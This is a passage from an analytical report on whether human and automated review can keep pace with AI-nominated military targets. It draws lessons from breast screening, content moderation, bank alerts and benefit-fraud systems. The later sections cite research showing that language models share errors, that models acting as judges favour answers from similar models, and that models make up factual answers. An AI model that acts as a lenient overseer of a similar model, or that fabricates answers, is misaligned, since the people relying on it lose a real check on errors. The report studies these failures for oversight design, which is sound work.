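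Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's output makes sense because people tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive, which is called anchoring. It also leaves a record of each time the machine changed someone's mind. But the cadets, the public and the pathologists all answered first, and wrong advice still misled some of them. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helps.

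### What a laboratory task cannot show

The problem also arises outside laboratories. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says military officials worry about overreliance on AI, which they describe with the phrase "The computer said to do this." We cannot tell from such remarks how often it happens.

The rates from the aircraft task do not transfer directly to a headquarters. Participants made ten decisions alone in about 12 minutes, nobody would die if they were wrong, and no superior was pressing them for more targets. Real staff work in teams for weeks, so they may be more tired but also have colleagues who notice mistakes. They are also likely to see wrong advice far less than half the time, which could make them less watchful. West Point cadets have not yet served as officers or targeting specialists,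 and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Experiments on individuals also provide little evidence about errors that come from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation. They interpret the use of Lavender this way, as a result of the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. They also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

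Gaube and colleagues also note that reviewers can catch only detectable errors. Kahn and colleagues left the hardest rounds out of their main test because the pictures hid a feature that participants needed to check the advice. Someone reviewing the Minab school from a record that still listed it as a military building was in much the same position as a participant in those rounds.

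## High-volume human review in medicine, content moderation and fraud detection

Staff at hospitals, social media companies, banks and insurers check what software has scored or flagged, sometimes in seconds. Their work can show how large groups of reviewers perform on real cases over months or years, whereas laboratory experiments show how one hurried person responds to a machine's answer. In some of these fields, somebody later learns which decisions were wrong.

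### Breast screening

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the process in Norway. There, the two radiologists work independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or three radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In 2024, they discussed 7.2% of examinations and recalled 3.2% of the women screened. Screening found cancer in 0.63% of the women.

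Across 438,484 mammogram readings, the median time was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds. The median is close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each name in Gaza. But a mammogram reader sees the relevant evidence on the screen, in the same standard views every time, while the officer had only a voice to judge by.

Norwegian radiologists also spend much longer on doubtful cases. For every 1,000 women, two readings per woman at 41 seconds each take about 23 hours. Discussing 72 cases takes about seven hours of radiologists' time, and further tests for 32 women take about 32 hours if each takes the hour the programme plans for. The total is about 62 hours, and more than half of it goes to the 3% of women who have further tests.

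### The Swedish trial

Radiologists are scarce, so Swedish researchers tested whether software could replace some of the second readings of mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

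Readers could see the score from the start. The program also drew marks around suspicious areas, but the researchers told readers to turn these on only at the end of their own reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main result, which concerns interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the number in each group.

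| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and radiologists found more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. Reading time may have fallen by less, because a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read the images may take longer over them.

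The trial does not show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers. ecancer calls the result a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues respond that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the AI group did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

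A high score brought a woman more scrutiny by adding a second radiologist, and the most a reader could do was recall her for tests. The researchers told readers to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, yet readers recalled only 38.9% of them. With Lavender, by contrast, a high score reportedly put a man on a list of names that received almost no scrutiny.

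### An alert after the reader has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, where radiologists could use software to help read the images. The software tagged examinations it rated clearly normal. For those it rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had recorded that she saw nothing wrong. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

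Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Doctors eventually found cancer in 204 of the women, or about one for every 11 alerts. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in this highly suspicious group and 16 seconds for those the program had tagged as normal.

The German alert had two advantages over the re-vetting warnings that commanders reportedly overrode before the Minab strike. It marked a place on the image, so the radiologist could check it in a minute or two, and it was right often enough to be worth checking.

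Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the program had tagged as normal. They might have found more without the tag, since they read those images faster. The overall detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, but radiologists chose case by case whether to use the program, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Some of the study's authors worked for the company that makes the program.

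### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when software makes a mistake. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

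| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, not between readers with and without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. Sánchez adds that suggestions were wrong far more often than in a working clinic, and that no patient depended on the answers.

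In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, the same ten British screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without its help and 39% with it. They apparently felt reassured when the AI had marked nothing. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

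These experiments are compatible with the Swedish trial. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 1,000, and readers perform like the moderately experienced group. They will rate about 81% of all cases correctly, almost the same as if the program had never been wrong, but they will correct only two or three of its ten mistakes. Those mistakes would barely affect the results of a trial of the whole system, but they are the main concern for a target reviewer, whose job is to catch the nominations that the tool got wrong.

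Readers may also lose skill if they rely on AI. Sánchez reports that 19 endoscopists in Poland found bowel growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the loss is real, a headquarters that had relied on its tools for years could not assume that its analysts would still review targets as well by hand.

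### Content moderation

Social media companies use software to find posts that may break the law or their own rules, and users report other posts. The software can remove a post or send it to a moderator, who often works for a contractor. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file individual moderation decisions in a public database and issue periodic reports with totals, as *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains.

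According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the database has one field for whether software detected the post and another for whether software made the decision. Together, the fields can show that a program found a post and a person removed it, but not how long the person looked at it. Strike records with the same two fields would separate targets that software nominated from those that people proposed.

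The best-known figures on how long content moderators have for each decision are old. In 2017, Facebook moderators told the Guardian that they often had ten seconds. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), from New York University, reports that Facebook had about 15,000 moderators and flagged some three million items a day. If every moderator worked eight hours every day, each item could get at most 2.4 minutes on average. Barrett also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, admitted that moderators got more than one decision in ten wrong, which would be about 300,000 mistakes a day.

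Facebook said in 2020 that its software would rank most posts for moderators by how severe the possible harm was, how fast the posts were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules, instead of sending them in the order they arrived. Moderators would then see a threat of suicide before a spam link. This gets more benefit from the same number of moderators, but low-ranked posts may wait a long time.

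An unreviewed post usually stays online, so a long queue leaves harmful material visible. A backlog is usually easier to tolerate in targeting, as long as unreviewed targets stay off the strike list.

### What appeals reveal

Most of the public evidence on moderators' mistakes comes from users' complaints. Over two years, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

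The error rate for all moderation decisions is probably lower than 30%, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong. The 50 million reversals leave out an unknown number of mistakes, because some people with good grounds never appeal. Users can challenge decisions by people as well as by software, so the total does not show which is more reliable.

Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, compared with the 165 million internal appeals. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it examined from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The centre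 complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently, so some reversals may reflect a platform's failure to defend its decision.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the centre accepts disputes about harmful content a platform has left up, as well as about posts it has removed. An appeals system limited to removals would miss harmful content that platforms wrongly leave up.

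The EU also requires platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals and to explain how they calculated them, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed. If users publish 10,000 rule-breaking posts and the software removes 8,000 posts, of which 7,600 broke the rules, precision is 95% and recall is 76%.

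A platform can estimate precision by having people re-examine a sample of what it removed. To estimate recall, it also has to search the posts it left up. Without that search, a platform could report 99% precision while its software removed only the most blatant material and missed most of the rest. The rules also require accuracy figures for each official EU language, which could reveal software that works well in German but badly in Maltese. No comparable rule requires armed forces to publish such figures for targeting tools.

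Platforms used to report in different formats with different categories. A common template now makes it possible to compare their reports and check them against the database, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. But a comparison of error rates will still depend on what each company counts as an error, since careful moderators can disagree about whether a joke is hateful and no laboratory test can settle the question.

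### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag payments that might hide the proceeds of crime, such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount that the bank must report. An analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or investigates further. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank reports the activity to the authorities.

Few of the alerts that banks review draw any follow-up from the authorities. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 American banks, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of alerts did not lead to a report. The authorities typically followed up about 4% of the reports, or one or two for every 1,000 alerts. The institute represents large banks, which would like lighter rules, but the industry commonly puts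 its false-alarm rate at 90% or more.

The same banks had about 14,000 people working on financial crime. If they did nothing but review the year's 16 million alerts, each person would handle about 1,140 and have at most an hour and a half per alert. Many of them do other work, and the easiest alerts probably take minutes.

Calling 96% of alerts false is a simplification, because an analyst may close an alert on a real criminal who has a plausible story, and the bank will probably never find out. An innocent customer may also be reported and never know, because American law forbids the bank to tell him. Analysts therefore get very little feedback on either kind of mistake.

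Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report suspicious activity, which encourages analysts to report customers when unsure. Most people they wrongly report suffer no obvious harm, though some lose their accounts. In Gaza, the demand for more targets that officers described also pushed reviewers to approve doubtful cases, and mistakes there can kill people.

### Michigan's unemployment system

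Michigan let software accuse people of fraud. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare what people on benefits had reported with information from employers. When the records differed, the system sent the person a questionnaire.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), accepting the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case. People had ten days to reply to a questionnaire, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer used, and the system treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded its money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

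After claimants sued, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings up to August 2015. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports the results.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings re-examined | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

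The lower figure does not prove that people halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Staff may have handled a different kind of case, and "some human involvement" could mean a thorough investigation or a single click.

But if the two groups of cases were alike, 850 of every 1,000 accusations would have been wrong and 150 right. Staff would have had to approve about 118 of the wrong ones, along with the 150 right ones, for errors to make up 44% of approvals. They would have rejected the other 732, a catch rate of 86%. Even a good review can therefore leave almost half of the approved cases wrong if the tool is wrong often enough. A headquarters has to know how often its tool is wrong before it can decide whether a given catch rate is high enough.

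The scale of the mistakes became known because the agency reopened tens of thousands of files. The people it had accused were alive to complain, had lawyers and could show payslips. The agency could also refund the money, although refunds came too late for people who had already lost a home or gone bankrupt.

### Cigna's denied claims

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, described how doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, signed denials in bulk. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check bills against a list of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor to deny.

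Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said he and his colleagues could submit a batch of 50 in ten seconds without opening a patient's file. The company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple code-matching software that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

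This reply does not dispute that doctors signed without reading the files. It is partly reasonable, because if the only question is whether two codes match, neither ten minutes of study by a doctor nor the doctor's signature adds much. But a patient who receives the bill could easily believe that a physician had considered her case. A refusal to pay can also make people avoid the next test.

The law can encourage this kind of signature. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that adds a person to the process may avoid the duties that come with those rights, whatever the person does. The Israeli military uses the same word when it says that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. Wilson and colleagues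 want anyone who claims that a human is "in the loop" to show what effect the human has. Cigna could have done this by reporting the share of flagged claims that its doctors decided to pay.

### The conditions for workable bulk review

Breast screening gets good results from readings of less than a minute, while human involvement gave little protection in MiDAS and PxDx. Six conditions explain the difference better than time per case does.

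| Condition | Breast screening | Content moderation | Fraud and claims | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone later learns the right answer | Usually, from biopsies and cancer registries | Sometimes, but rules leave room for dispute | Seldom for bank alerts; in Michigan, after a lawsuit | Seldom |
| Reviewers get feedback | Yes, on women they recall | Some, through reversals | Little | Little |
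| The person affected can appeal | Can return to a doctor with symptoms | Yes | Formally in Michigan and at Cigna; not against a bank's report | No |
| The decision is reversible | A recall is; a missed cancer may not be | Usually | Mostly, but often late | No |
| Someone measures the reviewers | Yes | Increasingly | Often by volume | Rarely in public |
| Doubt leads to a safe default | Yes, more tests | No, since both choices can do harm | Possible, but MiDAS did the opposite | Usually possible |

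A suspected fighter cannot appeal before a strike, and nobody can reverse it afterwards. A force cannot tell him that it plans to bomb his house and ask whether it has the right man. Another officer can argue on his behalf, but she will not know facts that only he could have told her, such as that he bought the phone last month. People outside the organisation find mistakes that its reviewers missed in content moderation and benefit claims. Targeting reviewers have to find such mistakes alone, so they need better evidence and more time than a moderator.

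Military forces can check some of their targeting decisions against known answers. In medicine, pathologists can examine tissue under a microscope and usually agree on whether it is cancer. Whether a dead man belonged to an armed group may stay in dispute for years, but investigators can often establish whether a building was a school. A force could therefore learn much more about errors in its records of buildings than in its lists of people. The difficulty of confirming who is a fighter also affects how the tools are trained. ecancer reports that the developers of the Swedish program trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, while Lavender was trained on data about people whom staff believed to be fighters.

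Feedback depends mostly on whether a headquarters chooses to pass on what it learns. Radiologists find out whether the women they recalled had cancer, and Hernström and colleagues think this may have increased their trust in the AI during the trial. Clinics can also show radiologists what they missed, since an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer. A targeting staff could likewise show vetters their confirmed mistakes, but these are few and arrive late, so it would also need to include near misses, such as a strike that someone called off when children appeared.

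Measuring reviewers' performance is the easiest condition to meet, since a force already controls the folders and the staff. It could plant errors in the folders or recheck a random sample of decisions. The Swedish trial suggests also assigning target folders at random to one reviewer or two. A headquarters could similarly show the software's summary to some reviewers at the start and to others only after they had recorded their own view. A senior team with several hours for each folder could then judge a sample from every group. This would require no strikes, and it would show whether adding a second reviewer or delaying the summary catches more of the errors that a careful review can find.

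Someone also has to review results across many cases. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently. It missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was because they saw one alert at a time. Gaube and colleagues call for a separate layer of oversight in which specialists follow a system's performance across cases and can have it changed. For a targeting tool, those specialists would need the authority to withdraw it during a campaign.

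Holding reviewers individually accountable is a cheaper option. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people show less automation bias when they feel responsible for their own decisions. Cigna's doctors signed their denials, but this did not slow them down. Signing probably helps only if someone checks the decisions and reviewers have time to make them properly.

A safe default is easy to program. Software can keep a target off the strike list until a reviewer has recorded what evidence she examined, and it can wait when a question goes unanswered. MiDAS, which counted a missing answer against the accused, shows the danger of the opposite rule. If a targeting system approved any nomination that nobody had objected to within an hour, it would approve more targets without review as the backlog grew.

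A radiologist who is unsure can order another scan, and the woman waits a few more days. A commander deciding whether to strike a launcher may not have that much time, but for a building on a list that staff have kept for years, the equivalent of a recall is another drone flight or a call to someone who knows the street. If reviewers of 1,000 nominations a day wanted ten hours of drone video for only 3.2% of them, the Norwegian recall rate, they would need 320 hours of video a day, or more than 13 drones in the air around the clock. The coalition against ISIS often could not spare that many. Screening programmes can rely on quick first readings because clinics have enough staff and equipment to examine the doubtful cases properly.

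## Whether automated cross-checks can keep pace with automated nomination

Computing power is unlikely to keep automated cross-checks from matching the pace of automated nomination. If software can nominate 5,000 targets a day, other software can compare that many records with maps, lists and images. It is harder to establish which errors these comparisons can reveal and who deals with the alerts they produce.

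### What software can compare

The age of the information is the easiest thing to check, because a program only has to subtract one date from another, but it needs the right date. If an analyst corrects the spelling in a ten-year-old record, the database may show today's date even though nobody has looked at the building in ten years.

A check on age would also flag a great many records. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, and that staff fell far behind. He also said that they had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If 200,000 records each needed two hours of re-vetting every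 four years, about 27 analysts would have to work ten hours a day, every day, on Iran alone.

Matching a target against the no-strike list is also simple, since a program can calculate the distance between two sets of coordinates. But people still have to keep the list up to date, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the civilian-harm teams Hegseth cut had helped compile such lists, including entries for schools.

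Public maps could fill some of the gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an automated check against sites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine, and that the Pentagon introduced an effort along these lines that June. The Minab school appeared in Iranian business listings, so such a check might well have flagged it. However, someone has to decide how close to a school a target must be to trigger a flag. If a city has two schools per square kilometre, placed at random, a 100-metre threshold would flag about 6% of the buildings nominated as targets, and a 300-metre threshold would flag about 43%.

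Software can also line up an old satellite image with a new one and mark the differences. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the Minab school was separate from the base by 2016, and that the wall that cut off a nearby clinic went up between 2022 and 2024. A program that began in 2020 to compare each year's image with the previous year's could have flagged the clinic but would probably have missed the school, which had changed earlier. To catch the school, it would have had to compare newer images with the one analysts used when they first classified the building. Such a program also has to ignore shadows, parked lorries and new roofs, or it will flag almost everything.

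The analyst's 2019 remark about the school shows why it is worth comparing databases. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least two systems in which analysts enter remarks about images have had no link to the official target database. Even if they were linked, software would still have to compare a written remark with the category in a target record. A language model could detect that a note about a new school contradicts a record that lists a naval facility, but it would need access to both the note and the record. Sources told Cohen that the Pentagon and Central Command had increasingly restricted planning details that the armed services used to share widely.

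A program can also count the sources in each folder and flag any folder that has only one when the rules require two. Two reports from the same informant should count as one source, so the program has to trace each report to its origin, which the folder may not record.

### What comparing records cannot settle

If a family moved into a warehouse last night and nobody reported it, all the records may agree and still be wrong. Someone has to observe the building again to learn how people are using it now, and a satellite image may show only an unchanged roof.

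A person's status is harder still to establish. Software might find that a suspected fighter's phone is at a bakery every working day, or that a man with his name is on a hospital's payroll. Either finding should make a reviewer doubt the nomination, but would not prove that the suspect is a civilian. Staff who disagree about what counts as membership of an armed group will also disagree about whether the software was right.

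Expected military advantage depends on the commander's aims and the enemy's response. A program can find useful evidence in past strikes on similar buildings and what followed them, but a person still has to judge whether this enemy will react the same way.

Some reports describe software that assesses the legal grounds for strikes. Air Force Times reported that Claude drafted legal justifications during the war with Iran, though accounts of its role conflict. Software could do parts of a legal review quite well, such as checking that a target folder contains a current estimate of civilian harm, that the estimate is below the limit and that the rules of engagement allow strikes in that district. Deciding whether the expected harm is excessive is different because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit.

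Woodcock and Dorsey argue that language models are unsuitable for legal reasoning or validating facts because they are built for fluency and pattern completion. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. A model given the target folder should do better than one answering from memory, but like a human lawyer, it would depend on the folder being accurate.

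### The slow replacement of MIDB

Automated checks would get much of their data from MIDB, the same old database that still listed the Minab school as a military facility. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had already described it as "unable to meet current needs" (GAO 2020).

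DIA began work on MARS, its replacement for MIDB, in 2018. MARS is supposed to automate more of the work and cover subjects such as space and cyber capabilities, but its completion date has slipped repeatedly. In November 2023 the agency's director expected it to be fully operational in 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA ramps up new database on foreign military capabilities* (2023). A year later, Defense One (2024) reported that this would happen in 2026. The programme's head narrowed that to early 2026, after which the agency would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. In June 2026 both systems were in use, and the authoritative targeting data still relied on MIDB.

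MARS was still part of the agency's plans that August. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, reports that a shared system called the Common Intelligence Feed combines data from MARS with other intelligence. DIA's director also listed automated checking of open-source data among his technical priorities.

However, the programme may not survive in its present form. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Palantir has filed a protest against DIA's refusal to consider a commercial replacement. The agency replied that MARS already uses mostly off-the-shelf commercial software. A senior national security official told Axios that the government could cancel MARS and redesign it to reflect advances in AI. If Palantir won that work, the same company would supply both the platform staff use to nominate targets and the database they use to check them.

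Moving data to a more modern database will copy its errors, such as a school recorded as a naval facility, unless someone looks at the buildings again. CNN's sources said that outdated intelligence on Iran came from MARS as well as MIDB, according to Straight Arrow News.

Checking the records themselves is slow. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2017 the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, using new satellite images and other intelligence. The most important updates took more than a year. Even if the agencies had updated 5,000 records in a year, they would have averaged only about 14 a day.

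### Why a second check may add little

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose that two checks each miss 20 out of 100 wrong targets. If their misses are independent, the second check will miss 20% of the 20 that got past the first, so an average of 4 will get past both. If both checks rely on the same stale record and miss the same errors, all 20 will get through.

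Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

Adding more checks of the same record soon stops helping. Suppose a check misses 20% of wrong targets, 15% because of errors in the record itself, which rereading cannot reveal, and 5% through oversights that another check might catch. Two such checks would together miss 15.3%, and ten would still miss 15%. Pairing the first check with one that used a fresh drone image would work better, even if the second check were much weaker. If the second check missed half of all wrong targets, the two together would miss only 10%, provided that their misses were independent.

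Putting all the tools on one platform can make it harder to keep them independent of one another. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has already replaced several separate systems. Two separate systems might disagree about a building, which would alert someone to a problem. If every tool uses the same data feed, they may all agree because they share a mistake.

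Even a system that combines different kinds of evidence can mislead the people who use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system with access to both signals intelligence and open-source data had led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

### One language model checking another

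Using one model to review another's target nominations looks like an easy way to get a second check. There may be many nominations to review, since Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a language model from xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours. Kane and Chaudhry report that since May 2026 the Pentagon has authorised eight suppliers of advanced AI for its most highly classified networks, up from one. The Pentagon could therefore have one company's model check another's.

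Research on correlated errors suggests that using a second model to check the first model's nominations would help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

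In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured the answers of models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. The paper relied largely on standard test questions, so its figures do not carry over directly to intelligence files. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that a second company's model provides an independent check.

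The second model's input probably matters as much as who built the model. If it is given the first model's summary and asked whether the building is a naval facility, it can do little more than check the argument. If it is given only the coordinates and recent images and asked what is there, it has a chance of identifying the building as a school. In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), US Army officer Matthew Fecteau warns that human reviewers, too, may increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

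### Two thousand alerts a day

Adding independent checks catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. If five checks each independently flag 10% of correct records, together they flag 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵). With 5,000 records a day and 40% of them flagged, people have 2,000 alerts to resolve. The bottleneck would then be resolving alerts rather than reviewing nominations, because the 50 reviewers in the earlier example would have 15 minutes for each alert and no time for the other 3,000 records.

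Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 targets are wrong and the checks flag 80 of them. Only one alert in 25 is then justified, which is similar to the share of American banks' money-laundering alerts that led to a report. If a 30-minute review catches 80% of wrong targets, as assumed earlier, a 15-minute review catches about 55%. Reviewers would reject 44 of the 80 wrong targets that were flagged and approve 36. Another 20 would pass without an alert, for a total of 56 wrong approvals a day. If the same people instead spent six minutes on every target, there would be 72.

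More selective checks would help much more. If they flagged only 500 records, including the same 80 wrong ones, reviewers would have an hour for each alert and would catch about 77 of the errors. Total wrong approvals would fall to 23. This assumes the evidence needed to catch the errors is available, since an extra 45 minutes with an outdated record may reveal nothing.

An overloaded headquarters might use another program to close alerts. This could work for duplicates and obvious errors, such as a map that places a school in the sea. But a program that resolved conflicts in favor of the official database would have closed an alert about the Minab school, because the database listed the site as a military facility.

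### Flags that advise and flags that block

An advisory flag warns the reviewer but lets the target go forward, while a blocking flag keeps the target off the strike list until someone resolves the problem. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike required a senior officer's approval, which made them formally closer to blocking flags, but in practice they were little more than advisory.

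The strength of a block depends on what staff must do to remove it. Signing off takes seconds, while obtaining a recent image and a written finding from an analyst who did not nominate the target takes real work. Staff may still find shortcuts. For example, if the block depends only on the date of the record, someone might remove it by opening the record and saving it again.

Blocking can also delay many correct targets. If all 2,000 alerts were blocking and each took half an hour to resolve, the 50 reviewers would clear 1,000 a day and the backlog would grow by 1,000 a day. Commanders would soon want to loosen the checks or switch them off. An enemy could also exploit the checks by labelling a barracks as a clinic on a public map. Homeland Security News Wire expects armed forces to attack the data that their opponents' AI systems use. A false label should not protect a barracks for long,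 but it is reasonable for the attacker to look more closely because of it.

Blocking therefore makes most sense for specific alerts about severe harm, if there are few of them. A match with the no-strike list would qualify, as would a school on a public map at the target's coordinates. Old records could produce advisory flags that help staff decide what to re-vet first, and a block only if a strike could also kill many civilians. Troops under fire would need an exception, but it should not cover a building that has been on a target list for years.

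### The case for automated checks

Automated checks apply the same rules to every record and do not tire. They can log every comparison, so investigators could later see which alerts appeared and who cleared them. They can also search the whole database every night in the years before a war, when there is plenty of time to examine a suspicious building. Several of the checks described above could have found the Minab school from public listings or commercial images. Fecteau, who blames that strike more on flawed intelligence than on AI, thinks AI can help validate targets as long as lawyers review them and commanders decide.

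Automated checks could also free analysts for harder cases, such as buildings that civilians and fighters share. Woodcock and Dorsey are wary of removing delays from the process, because delays give people time to doubt and verify. An analyst who compares coordinates by hand might notice a playground she was not looking for, but she would probably find more if she spent the same hours studying images of doubtful buildings. Analysts would not gain this time for harder cases if the headquarters used it to process more nominations.

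A program's catch rate is also easier to measure than a person's. Staff could run the program overnight on 10,000 test records with planted errors. If it caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. The Pentagon is poorly placed to run such tests. Kane and Chaudhry report that it relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models, and that Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in 2025. Its AI strategy also requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. Each new version may miss different errors, so staff would have to repeat the test for each one.

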